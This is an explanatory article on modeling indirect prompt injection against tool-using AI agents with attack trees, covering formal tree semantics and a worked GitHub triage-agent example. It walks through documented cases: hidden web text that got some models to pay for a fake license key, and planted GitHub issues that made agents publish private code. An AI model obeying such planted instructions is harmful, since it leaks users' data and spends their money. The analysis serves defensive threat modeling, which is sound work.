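# Attack trees for indirect prompt injection against tool-using AI agents

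## Tool-using agents and indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results. The attacker, who has no access to the agent, leaves instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. If the model treats those instructions as part of its task, the agent may send a payment, forward private mail or run a program for the attacker. Security engineers describe other multi-step attacks with attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Whether attack trees suit indirect prompt injection depends on how the attack works through the agent's loop.

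### The agent loop

A language model takes in and produces text, so the program around it has to carry out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model emits a structured request for one of them. Ordinary code then runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

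*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Codex first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. This text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model continues the sequence with either an answer to the user or a request for a tool call. For example, if the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the model requests a shell command that prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model answers without requesting a tool. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so text from the README stays in the prompt at every later step, at least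 until the conversation grows so long that Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

The README and the user's request now sit in one stream of text, though the user wrote only one of them. Developers mark the difference. In Codex, for example, each item of the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But a role is a label inside the text, and only training makes the model follow it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. A programmer can send a query in which the user's input fills a marked slot, and the database engine will never run the contents of that slot as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it only predicts the next token from the text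 so far. The article concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a set of injection tests for agents, write the loop down formally. At step $t$ the agent has a context

$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\, C_{\text{user}},\, C_{\text{agent},t},\, C_{\text{env},t}),$$

made up of the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and everything that has come in from outside. A function $\Gamma$ turns the context into the model's input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model proposes an output, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$. If the output is a tool call, a gate $\mathcal{P}$ looks at the context and the call and returns one of three decisions: allow, review (a human must approve) or block. Only an allowed call runs at once, and its result joins $C_{\text{env}}$ for the next step. The notation shows where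 the trouble starts. The context has four parts with different claims to trust, and $\Gamma$ flattens them into a single sequence. The gate stands outside the model, so it can still apply a rule that the model has failed to follow.

Mistakes in labeling make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent OpenClaw passed messages from any member of a group chat to the model under the role "user", which it also uses for its owner's requests. All fifteen of their group-chat attacks succeeded against each of the five models they tested, which they attribute at least partly to how OpenClaw handles chat messages.

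### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. The term first referred to what is now called direct prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this as an attack by the system's primary user, who writes instructions meant to override those of the application's designer. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions.

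In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the system by controlling a resource that it reads. NIST notes that the victim is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate, who never interacts directly with the recruiter's system, hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described and named indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. Their paper already describes much of what attackers have done since. They distinguished passive delivery, where a search retrieves a page containing the payload (the text the attacker plants),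 from active delivery, where the attacker sends the payload, for example by email. They foresaw that attackers would use search-engine optimization to push poisoned pages up the results. They also described two-part payloads, in which the first part is a short instruction to fetch a longer text from elsewhere.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker. But the attacker usually has to write the payload without knowing what the user will ask for or which model will read it.

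Sources draw the boundary of indirect injection differently. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind, supply-chain injection, for payloads in a model's training data or in the document databases that some agents consult. NIST counts a poisoned document database as indirect injection. For modeling an attack, the distinction that matters is whether the agent reads the payload while it works, which it does with a poisoned database but not with poisoned training data.

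Some tasks require an agent to act on instructions that arrive through a tool, so it cannot ignore them all. For example, users ask agents to follow the steps in a configuration file, or to choose between two actions based on a document's contents. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that most tests leave them out. They found that many defenses look effective under such tests because the defenses suppress outside content, but fail on tasks that need it. In these tasks, the attacker aims to make the payload look like content the agent needs to act on.

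### Four stages

An injection that ends in harm goes through four stages, each of which depends on a different party or component.

- Setup: the attacker plants the payload where an agent may find it. The attacker controls this stage, within the limits of what outsiders can write to.
- Retrieval: the agent reads the payload. Here the agent's task decides, since the task determines which pages the agent opens and which searches it runs.
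- Compliance: the model follows the payload and proposes the tool call that the attacker wants. This depends on the model.
- Action: the harmful tool call runs. This depends on the permissions, meaning which tools the agent has, what limits they carry, and whether a gate or a person checks the call first.

In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, retrieval is the step at which the payload enters $C_{\text{env}}$. Compliance is a proposal $u_t$ that serves the attacker, and action occurs only if the gate lets that proposal through.

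Nobody fully controls any stage. An attacker cannot choose the agent's task but can write a page that suits a common one. Whether the agent complies varies from run to run, even with the same model and page, because models usually pick tokens partly at random. Brodt and colleagues list this as a difference from older injection attacks, whose outcome is deterministic. A defender has the most control over the permissions stage. David C advises assuming that the model can be confused and using ordinary code to limit what it can do. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the tools one would give the stranger.

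Brodt and colleagues instead divide the process into seven stages, modeled on the "kill chains" that security analysts use to describe intrusions into computer networks. The first stage, initial access, covers both setup and retrieval and ends once the payload is in the model's context. The second, jailbreaking, bypasses the model's training to refuse and corresponds to part of compliance. Reconnaissance, persistence, remote command and spread to other systems come next, followed by the attacker's final action. The longer list suits attacks that behave like malware, but Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip or merge stages. A payload that asks for something the model would do anyway needs no jailbreak. The shorter list has the advantage that all its stages still apply to such an attack, which needs setup, retrieval, compliance and action.

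### A campaign on the open web

In the summer of 2026, the security company Zscaler reported a case that shows all four stages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library. Mascellino (2026) covered the findings on July 6 in a news article with the same title.

For the setup, the attacker filled the page with keywords from searches about installing packages and fixing their errors, so that it would rank high in the results. In the payload, the attacker presented a payment as a routine repair, claiming that a certain error meant a license key was missing and that the key cost three dollars. The payload appeared on the page twice. One copy was in metadata meant for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary page text. The other was in a passage that the page's styling placed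 far off screen, where a program reading the page's code would see it but a person would not. Retrieval would follow when a coding agent searched for the library. Compliance meant accepting the payment as part of the programming task. The action was a card payment or a small cryptocurrency transfer, after which the page displayed a fake key.

The attacker also targeted human programmers by offering them the same fake key for sale when they opened the page in an ordinary browser. Zscaler traced ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site, to the same attacker. SC Media reports that the other lures included small payments to settle copyright disputes.

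To test whether the page would work, Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong. The test ran in a sandbox without real money, and Zscaler had deliberately set no spending limit, so nothing at the action stage blocked the payment. The test measured compliance in one configuration, and Zscaler does not estimate how often a working agent would come across the page. Zscaler also does not identify any agent outside the test that paid the attacker. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks that used the same address.

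A second site in the report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official site. The attacker wanted a false recommendation, which would cause harm later, when a user trusted it. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the genuine site was also in the context. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the agent read it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was the only site in its context. Compliance therefore depends on both the model and the other content in its context.

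Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also published observations of injections in live websites. Its article opens with a request that AI agents treat the examples as educational and not follow them.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure in tests of injection is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached. Zhao and colleagues spell out what counts. For each test case $i$ they set $A_i = 1$ if the attacker's content affected what the agent did, and $M_i = 1$ if the attacker's concrete goal came about, for instance if the money moved. Both are otherwise zero. Over $n$ cases, in percent,

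$$\text{ASR} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i M_i .$$

Because the formula is a product, a case counts as a successful attack only if both conditions hold. This excludes cases where an agent considers the payload but then rejects it, or sends a file to the wrong address by its own mistake.

By this definition, Zscaler's four in 26 is not an attack success rate, because it counts models and doesn't measure how often each would pay if the test were repeated. A true rate also depends on which cases the testers chose, since it is an average over them. *LivePI* has 169 cases, of which 150 arrive by email, local file or public web post and only four through a link to a code repository. The overall rate for GPT-5.3-Codex was 27.2%, but it would be about 51% if group chat, email, files, web posts and repositories each counted equally.

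The attack success rate also doesn't show how far a failed attack got. The model may have ignored the payload, or it may have proposed the harmful call and had it blocked by a gate. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defenses, therefore records three things separately: whether the attacker's exact goal was reached, whether the user's task was completed, and which tool calls changed something outside the agent. The record of tool calls reveals attacks that partly succeeded, but it needs interpretation because the same tool can make both the changes the user asked for and those the attacker wanted.

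In tests of this kind, the testers also arrange the first two stages, setup and retrieval, by planting the payload and giving the agent a task that leads to it. The resulting rate therefore measures how often the agent complies and acts once the payload has arrived. Estimating the risk to a real user also requires the probabilities of setup and retrieval, which these tests don't measure.

The stages also don't always follow one another promptly or end in a call that looks wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes payloads that enter an agent's long-term memory in one session and influence an unrelated session weeks later. It also describes harm that arises from a series of actions, each of which the agent was allowed to take. A diagram of the four stages in sequence would show neither. What would a formal model of these stages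 have to get right before a defender could use it to find the attacks that matter, or to judge how likely they are?

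## What an attack tree is and what it means

Attack trees became popular through a magazine article by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, took opening a safe as the attacker's goal, wrote it at the top of a diagram and put four ways of achieving it underneath. The main branches look like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
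    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it is easy to open later

The top node, called the root, represents the attacker's goal. A node's children are the nodes directly below it, which give the ways or steps to achieve it. A leaf is a node without children, a step the analyst has chosen not to break down further. An OR node succeeds if at least one of its children does. An AND node succeeds only if all of them do, so in this example listening to the owner works only if the owner says the combination.

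Schneier marked each leaf as possible or impossible and used these rules to work up the tree. This left two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He warned that the tree was only a sample and was incomplete.

The goal in his larger example is to read a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. Besides breaking the encryption, the tree has branches for recording the victim's keystrokes, watching the screen and modifying the program on the victim's disk. These are all much easier, so a longer encryption key would add little security, although PGP's users worried about key length. Schneier also noted that an analyst can attach a finished tree to a larger one as a branch, and then needs only the result at the smaller tree's root.

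The method is older than the article. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), Weiss introduced "threat logic trees" in 1991, with a tree for gaining administrator privileges on a Unix system. Amoroso proposed something similar in 1994, and both adapted the idea from reliability engineering. The name "attack tree" first appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues.

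### The Boolean meaning and minimal attack sets

Most people can draw a reasonable attack tree after reading Schneier, but checking whether two trees describe the same attacks requires a definition of what a tree means. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), a survey of formal methods for attack trees, describes two classical definitions. One treats the tree as a Boolean formula over its leaves, and the other as a collection of attacks.

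A small tree from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, illustrates the Boolean meaning. The attacker wants a victim's PIN. One way is to steal the notebook that contains it ($n$). The other is a cryptographic attack with two parts, intercepting transactions ($t$) and exploiting weak encryption ($p$). The formula is

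$$n \lor (t \land p).$$

An attack is then any set $A$ of leaves, meaning the steps that the attacker carries out. Whether $A$ reaches a node $v$ follows from a function defined from the leaves upward:

$$f(v,A)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v \text{ is a leaf and } v\in A,\\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an OR node and } f(u,A)=1 \text{ for some child } u,\\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an AND node and } f(u,A)=1 \text{ for every child } u,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

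Three leaves give eight possible sets, of which five reach the root: $\{n\}$, $\{n,t\}$, $\{n,p\}$, $\{t,p\}$ and $\{n,t,p\}$. (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list only three, but their definition also admits $\{n,t\}$ and $\{n,p\}$.) Three of these five contain steps the attacker could have skipped. A minimal attack set reaches the root but no longer does if any one leaf is removed. The minimal attack sets here are $\{n\}$ and $\{t,p\}$.

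Larger trees have too many sets to list, so the minimal sets are built from the leaves up. A leaf has one minimal set, containing only itself. An OR node gets all the sets of its children. An AND node gets every set that can be formed by merging one set from each child. In the PIN tree, the AND node merges $\{t\}$ and $\{p\}$ into $\{t,p\}$, and the root pools this with $\{n\}$. If the same leaf occurs in several places, the procedure can also produce sets that are not minimal, which must then be deleted. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard with such repetition, so no known method is fast on every tree.

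The minimal attack sets are the most useful thing a defender can extract from a tree. To block the root, the defender must make at least one leaf in every minimal set impossible. In the PIN tree, that means protecting the notebook and preventing either $t$ or $p$.

A plain attack tree has only AND and OR nodes, so it cannot represent an extra step that hurts the attacker. Such steps can occur in injection, where a second payload might trigger a filter that would have missed the first one.

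### The multiset meaning

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave attack trees the other classical meaning. They describe an attack as a multiset of steps, which is a set in which the same element may occur more than once. A tree means the collection of all its attacks. Write $M(x)$ for the attacks of a node $x$, and $\uplus$ for the union that adds up repeated elements. A leaf has a single attack, consisting of that leaf once, and the other nodes follow the rules

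$$M(\text{OR}(x,y)) = M(x)\cup M(y),$$
$$M(\text{AND}(x,y)) = \{A\uplus B : A\in M(x),\ B\in M(y)\}.$$

Mauw and Oostdijk's example is a tree for getting a free lunch, which represents six attacks. In two of them, the attacker orders a meal and then either sneaks out through the bathroom window or just runs. The tree groups these two under a node called "Eat-n-run", but that node does not appear in the resulting set of attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk argue that such grouping reflects how the analyst built the model and is not a property of the attacks. They also prove that two trees have the same meaning exactly when two rewriting rules can turn one into the other. One rule merges an AND node into an AND node above it. The other splits an AND node that contains a choice into separate attacks.

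The two meanings can differ even for a tree with three leaves. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which an attacker has to open three doors with the same key. If $o$ stands for opening a door, the tree is $\text{AND}(o,o,o)$. As a Boolean formula, this is $o\land o\land o$, which is equivalent to the single leaf $o$. Under the multiset meaning, the tree has one attack, $\{\!\{o,o,o\}\!\}$, which differs from $\{\!\{o\}\!\}$. The number of doors affects how long the attack takes but not whether it is feasible.

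The meanings can also differ when no single attack repeats a step. An example is $\text{OR}(a,\text{AND}(a,b))$, where $a$ is bribing the owner of the safe and $b$ is bringing a drill. The Boolean formula simplifies to $a$, since the bribe is enough without the drill. Mauw and Oostdijk's definition keeps two attacks, the bribe alone and the bribe with the drill.

Which meaning to use depends on what one wants to know. The Boolean meaning omits important information about an injection that needs the model to comply three times, because a model that complied once may refuse the next time.

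### Sequential AND

Neither meaning records the order of the steps. Wideł and colleagues point out that Schneier's own examples already relied on order. In one, the attacker has to get access to a hard drive before reading a file on it.

Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, made order explicit with a third type of node. A sequential AND, written SAND, succeeds only if all its children succeed in the given order. In their example an attacker wants full control of a file server. One route starts with a flaw in the file-transfer service, through which the attacker uploads a list of trusted computers ($ftp$). The attacker then uses this trust to run commands remotely ($rsh$), and finally exploits a flaw on the server itself to gain full privileges ($lobf$). The other route exploits flaws in the login service ($ssh$) and in an authentication library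 ($rsa$), in either order. The tree is

$$\text{OR}\big(\text{SAND}(\text{SAND}(ftp, rsh), lobf),\ \text{AND}(ssh, rsa)\big).$$

When the notation includes a sequential AND, a tree's meaning is a set of small graphs, one for each attack. Each leaf is an arrow. A sequential AND joins the graphs of its children end to end, and an ordinary AND places them side by side. The file-server tree therefore has two graphs, one with three arrows in a row and one with two arrows in parallel. Jhawar and colleagues proved that two trees without a sequential AND are equivalent under this definition exactly when they are under the multiset one.

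Order affects which attacks should count as successful. The Boolean meaning ignores order, so it counts an attack as successful even if the attacker plants the payload after the agent has read the page. Order also affects calculations such as attack time. If two steps take two and three hours, an attacker needs three hours to do them at the same time and five to do them in sequence. But a sequential AND doesn't specify how much time passes between steps, so it treats a payload that the agent obeys at once the same as one that sits in its memory for weeks.

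### Attack-defense trees

Schneier dealt with countermeasures by changing the values of leaves. For example, giving a raise to the person who knows the combination makes that person more expensive to bribe. The tree doesn't include the raise or anything the attacker might do in response.

Kordy and colleagues therefore added defense nodes to make attack-defense trees. A node can have children of its own type, which break it down by AND or OR, and one child of the opposite type, which is a countermeasure. The countermeasure can also be broken down and countered, to any depth. In their example, a company protects its customers' data with passwords. An attacker can guess these by trying the words in a dictionary, so the company requires strong passwords. Employees then write the passwords on notes or reuse them elsewhere, and the attacker looks for a note or breaks into another account. The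 root can be either player's goal, and in this tree it is the defender's. The player who owns the root is called the proponent, and the other is the opponent.

In the Boolean meaning, a node $x$ with countermeasure $y$ becomes $x\land\lnot y$. Suppose that $b$ is an attack, $d$ a defense against it, and $e$ an attack on the defense. The formula is

$$b\land\lnot(d\land\lnot e),\quad\text{which is equivalent to}\quad b\land(\lnot d\lor e).$$

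The attack works if the defense is absent or the attacker has defeated it. In the multiset meaning, each attack is a pair of what the proponent must do and what the opponent must not do. This tree has two pairs, $(\{\!\{b\}\!\},\{\!\{d\}\!\})$ and $(\{\!\{b,e\}\!\},\varnothing)$. The attacker succeeds by carrying out $b$ if the defender has not deployed $d$, or by carrying out both $b$ and $e$ whatever the defender does.

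The Boolean version assumes that every action someone carries out works fully. Kordy and colleagues note that this is rarely realistic, since a dictionary attack may not find the password. They offer an alternative with three values: ineffective, partially effective and fully effective. An AND node takes the lowest value among its children and an OR node takes the highest. Negation swaps the two extremes and keeps the middle value unchanged, so a fully effective attack against a partially effective defense is partially effective. This is closer to how models trained to ignore injected instructions behave. But "partially effective" covers both a defense that stops 90% of payloads and one that stops 10%.

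Kordy and colleagues describe the tree as a game between two players, but the game has no turns. The formula takes the complete list of each player's actions, and their order does not affect the result. It includes only the countermeasures and counterattacks that the analyst thought of.

### How the leaves relate to the goal

In all of these definitions, the text at the root has no effect on the tree's formal meaning. Mantel and Probst (2019) made this objection in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, using a tree for stealing money from a cash machine. The tree's formal meaning is a set of action sequences. In one, the attacker installs a card reader, reads the card's data, installs a camera and reads the PIN as the customer types it. The sequences stay the same if the root is relabelled "repair the cash machine". Mantel and Probst call the goals "mere decorations" in such definitions,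 including the multiset meaning and that of Jhawar and colleagues. This is a gap because analysts start from the goal when they build a tree, and their readers need it to judge whether the tree is relevant to them.

To fill the gap, Mantel and Probst add a description of how the system behaves. A run is a sequence of states and actions, where the actions may be those of the attacker, the system or other people. The attacker's goal becomes a logical formula that is true in some states and false in others, for example "the attacker has the card and knows its PIN". One can then ask whether a given attack achieves the goal in a given run. They found several reasonable ways to answer, depending on three choices:

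- Purity: what may happen between the steps of the attack. The options are anything at all, anything except further actions by the attacker, or nothing.
- Persistence: whether the goal has to hold only at some moment or from some moment on. A bank robber who later spends the money has still succeeded, but a spy may need to keep hold of a key even when its owner changes it.
- Causality: when the goal has to hold. The options are at any time, after the first step of the attack, after the last step, or immediately after the last step.

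Together these give 24 possible criteria for success, and some of them have odd results. In one example, Eva plans to enter a bank, draw a pistol, take a million dollars and leave. In the actual run, she enters and leaves, draws the pistol outside and puts it away. She goes back in, applies for a loan, takes the million and leaves. If anything may happen between the steps, this counts as a successful robbery even under the strictest option for causality, because all four planned steps occur in the right order and Eva ends up with the money. It no longer counts if the attacker may not take other actions between the steps.

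Mantel and Probst then examined five earlier publications on building attack trees using a system model. They found it surprisingly hard to work out which criterion each one used. Two of the five allowed anything to happen between the steps, as in Eva's case.

The repair gives the root a formal role. Once an analyst has chosen a criterion, "this attack achieves this goal" has a precise meaning, and tests of a tree's correctness depend on that precision. The repair handles causes less well, because all four options for causality concern only timing. Suppose an agent reads a payload with an instruction to pay some account, then makes that payment because the user had already asked for it. The events happen in the right order, but the payload did not cause the payment. Zhao and colleagues' definition of attack success rate excludes such cases. Mantel and Probst say that options with "a less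 temporal flavor" are possible, but don't define any.

They also argue that the leaves of an attack tree should be actions by the attacker only. They propose the name "exploit tree" for trees that also include actions by the system or bystanders. In their exploit tree for the cash machine, the customer has to put the card in the reader and type the PIN. By this standard, a tree with leaves for all four stages of an injection is an exploit tree, because the attacker acts only during setup. An exploit tree has the same syntax and formal meaning as an attack tree, but some of its leaves are things the attacker can decide to do, and others are things the attacker can only try to make more likely.

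The meaning of the labels themselves is still open. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, point out that a node can stand for a goal, an event, a situation or an object, and that its label, which has no formal meaning, is the only indication of which. They cite a published tree for an attack on an industrial control (SCADA) system. One of its minimal attacks consists of the leaf "Database", below the node "Incorrect estimates to customers", below the root "SCADA Compromised". These labels don't show what the attacker is supposed to do to the database.

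Oliveira and colleagues argue that formalizing labels with a system model only moves the ambiguity from the tree to the system model. They make this argument about other researchers' work, but it also applies to Mantel and Probst, since someone has to decide what each formula stands for. In an injection tree, for example, "the model complies" could mean that the AI model proposes the harmful call once in many attempts, or that it does so nearly every time. Oliveira and colleagues also suspect that two people modeling the same scenario would draw completely different trees, but they did not test this.

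### Fault trees and kill chains

Fault trees look almost the same as attack trees. Engineers use them to trace how component failures can lead to the failure of a whole system. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) dates them to Bell Labs in the 1960s. Both kinds of tree have AND and OR gates, and fault trees have others, such as a gate for failures that require at least $k$ out of $N$ components to fail. They differ in their leaves, which are component failures in a fault tree and an attacker's steps in an attack tree, as *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) explains.

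In a fault tree, nobody chooses which component fails, and reinforcing one part does not make another more likely to break. An attacker, by contrast, can choose among the branches of an OR node and switch to another when the defender closes one. A model's compliance resembles both cases, because nobody decides whether the model will comply in a particular run, but the attacker can keep rewriting the payload until it works more often.

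A kill chain, such as the seven stages of Brodt and colleagues, describes an attack as a single path. In attack tree notation, it is one sequential AND with no OR. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) similarly notes that analysts typically use attack trees to model how a goal breaks down, not the sequence of an attack. Attack graphs do follow sequences, but with many paths that can share steps. Setup, retrieval, compliance and action also form a chain when written in a row. They become a tree once the analyst adds alternatives, such as a payload arriving by web page, email or shared document. A security team can use the chain to work out how far an attack has got, but it also needs the alternatives to find out whether blocking email would stop the attack.

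## An injection drawn as an attack-defense tree

Suppose a software company hosts its code on GitHub, in public and private repositories. A coding agent looks after the public ones and triages their issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can file. It can read the company's private code, because a bug in one repository often has its cause in another. It can search for documentation on dependencies, the outside packages that the company's software uses. It can also publish by commenting on an issue, opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or sending a request to a website. An attacker wants to make private code public.

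### Two attacks on such agents

The company is made up, but researchers have carried out the attack on real software. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 4 Opus worked on a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers the site's functions to agents as tools. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. As the attacker, the researchers filed an issue in the Pacman repository. In the issue, which Willison quotes in a blog post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they praised the project, regretted that its author was not widely recognized, and asked for a remedy, which was to read the readme files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.

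The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, went through the private repositories and opened a pull request in the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request named private projects and gave the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

Every tool in this test worked as designed. Invariant Labs calls such a case a toxic agent flow, meaning an injection that triggers a harmful series of tool calls. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) breaks the attack into four steps: the attacker files the issue, the agent processes it, the issue's instructions make the agent read private data, and the data leaves in a pull request or an encoded reply. These steps describe a single path and omit the others the attacker could have tried.

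*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) reports a similar attack on an agent that handled issues for an organization. The agent ran on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that starts agents in response to events in a repository. The agent read each newly assigned issue, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, including private ones. The attacker disguised the planted issue as a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. The agent fetched the readme of a private repository and posted it as a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that no human had to approve the agent's actions.

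Both attacks were demonstrations, and neither report names a victim. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also attributes the leak partly to the workflow's configuration, so the GitLost case does not mean that every such workflow leaks. But the imaginary company has made the same choice by letting one agent read both strangers' issues and private code.

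### A first drawing with too many attacks

The four stages of an injection give the tree its main branches. The letters are for use in formulas.

- Private code becomes public (sequential AND)
  - Setup (OR)
    - The attacker plants the payload in an issue ($i$)
    - The attacker plants it in a dependency's readme ($r$)
  - Retrieval (OR)
    - The agent reads the payload during triage ($t$)
    - The agent finds it by searching for documentation ($s$)
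  - Compliance: the model follows the payload ($c$)
  - Action (sequential AND)
    - The agent reads private code ($p$)
    - The agent publishes it (OR)
      - In a comment ($m$)
      - In a pull request ($q$)
      - In a web request ($w$)

There are two choices for setup, two for retrieval and three for publishing, which gives $2\times 2\times 3=12$ minimal attack sets. Invariant Labs' attack is $\{i,t,c,p,q\}$, and Levi's is $\{i,t,c,p,m\}$.

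Another of the twelve sets is $\{r,t,c,p,m\}$, in which the attacker poisons a readme and the agent finds it while triaging issues. This can't happen at the company, because the agent opens issues during triage, never package documentation. The agent also can't find a poisoned issue by search, because its search covers only documentation. Each of these two impossible pairs appears in three sets, one for each way of publishing, so six of the twelve sets describe impossible attacks.

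The error comes from drawing setup and retrieval as separate OR nodes under an AND, which lets every way of planting a payload combine with every way of reading it. Nakibly and Babo (2026) explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the two are linked on GitHub. A project's maintainers write its readme, and visitors' agents read it. The maintainers' own agents read issues, which anyone can write.

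Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for instructions that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, 39 of them in issues. Seventeen of the 43 addressed a triage agent. Nine used the names of the target agent's own tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attacker must have read those files first. These attackers chose where to plant the payload because they knew what would read it. The researchers found attacks in only four of two million readmes, and these were two payloads, each in two copies of a repository. These counts exclude visible instructions, such as those in Invariant Labs' issue.

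The user's request also affects whether a planted file does any harm. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put malicious code in the test files of real repositories and gave the Codex agent ordinary programming tasks. The code stole a planted secret in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, but in 8.6% when the task was to fix a bug, although the payload was in the same place. The payload was a program, not an instruction to the model, so these rates don't carry over to injection. But they do show that assessing a setup requires considering the task that leads the agent to it.

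### Two sequences

The remedy is to keep each way of planting the payload together with the way the agent reaches it. Writing $A$ for the action branch, the new tree is

$$\text{OR}\big(\text{SAND}(i,t,c,A),\ \text{SAND}(r,s,c,A)\big),\qquad A=\text{SAND}\big(p,\text{OR}(m,q,w)\big).$$

As a Boolean formula, this is

$$\big((i\land t)\lor(r\land s)\big)\land c\land p\land(m\lor q\lor w).$$

Two routes and three ways of publishing give six minimal attack sets, all of them possible.

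The six surplus sets in the first drawing could have led the company to pay for a defense it didn't need. According to that drawing, a defender who wants to stop the attack before the model sees the payload must block both setups, $i$ and $r$, or both kinds of retrieval, $t$ and $s$. In the new tree, blocking one leaf in each sequence is enough, so the defender can also block $i$ and $s$, or $t$ and $r$. Suppose the company stops strangers from filing issues and turns off the documentation search. It is now safe from both routes, but the first drawing would still list three attacks, in which triage finds a poisoned readme. The surplus sets would also inflate any probability computed from the tree.

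The new tree contains $c$ twice, and the two may not be the same step. *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) describes a program for drawing attack-defense trees in which nodes with the same name stand for the same action and automatically receive the same value. That is right for $p$, since the agent reads the same private code on both routes, but doubtful for compliance. A readme normally contains instructions, such as how to install the package, so a model may be more likely to follow an instruction there than in a stranger's bug report. An analyst can allow for this by using two leaves, $c_i$ and $c_r$. There are still six sets, but a defense can then affect one kind of compliance without the other.

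This agent's pairing of issues with triage can also change. If the company later lets the agent search old issues for duplicates, the agent can find a poisoned issue by searching, and the tree needs a third sequence, $\text{SAND}(i,s,c,A)$, which brings the number of sets to nine. Even closed issues would be dangerous, because closing an issue leaves its text in place. When Nakibly and Babo checked their 43 attacks in November 2026, 34 were still online and unchanged.

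### What each defense leaves

The table shows how many of the six attack sets remain if the company deploys one defense and the defense works perfectly.

| Defense | Stage | Sets left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop strangers from filing issues | Setup | 3 |
| Show the agent only issues by trusted authors | Retrieval | 3 |
| Use a model that refuses every payload | Compliance | 0 |
| Scan outgoing text for passwords and keys | Action | 6 |
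| Block web requests | Action | 4 |
| Allow only one repository per session | Action | 1 |
| Use a token that cannot read private code | Action | 0 |

Stopping strangers from filing issues removes the issue route and leaves the three sets that begin with a readme. It also removes most of the reason for having a triage agent. The company can't do much about setup on the readme route, because other people write the readme.

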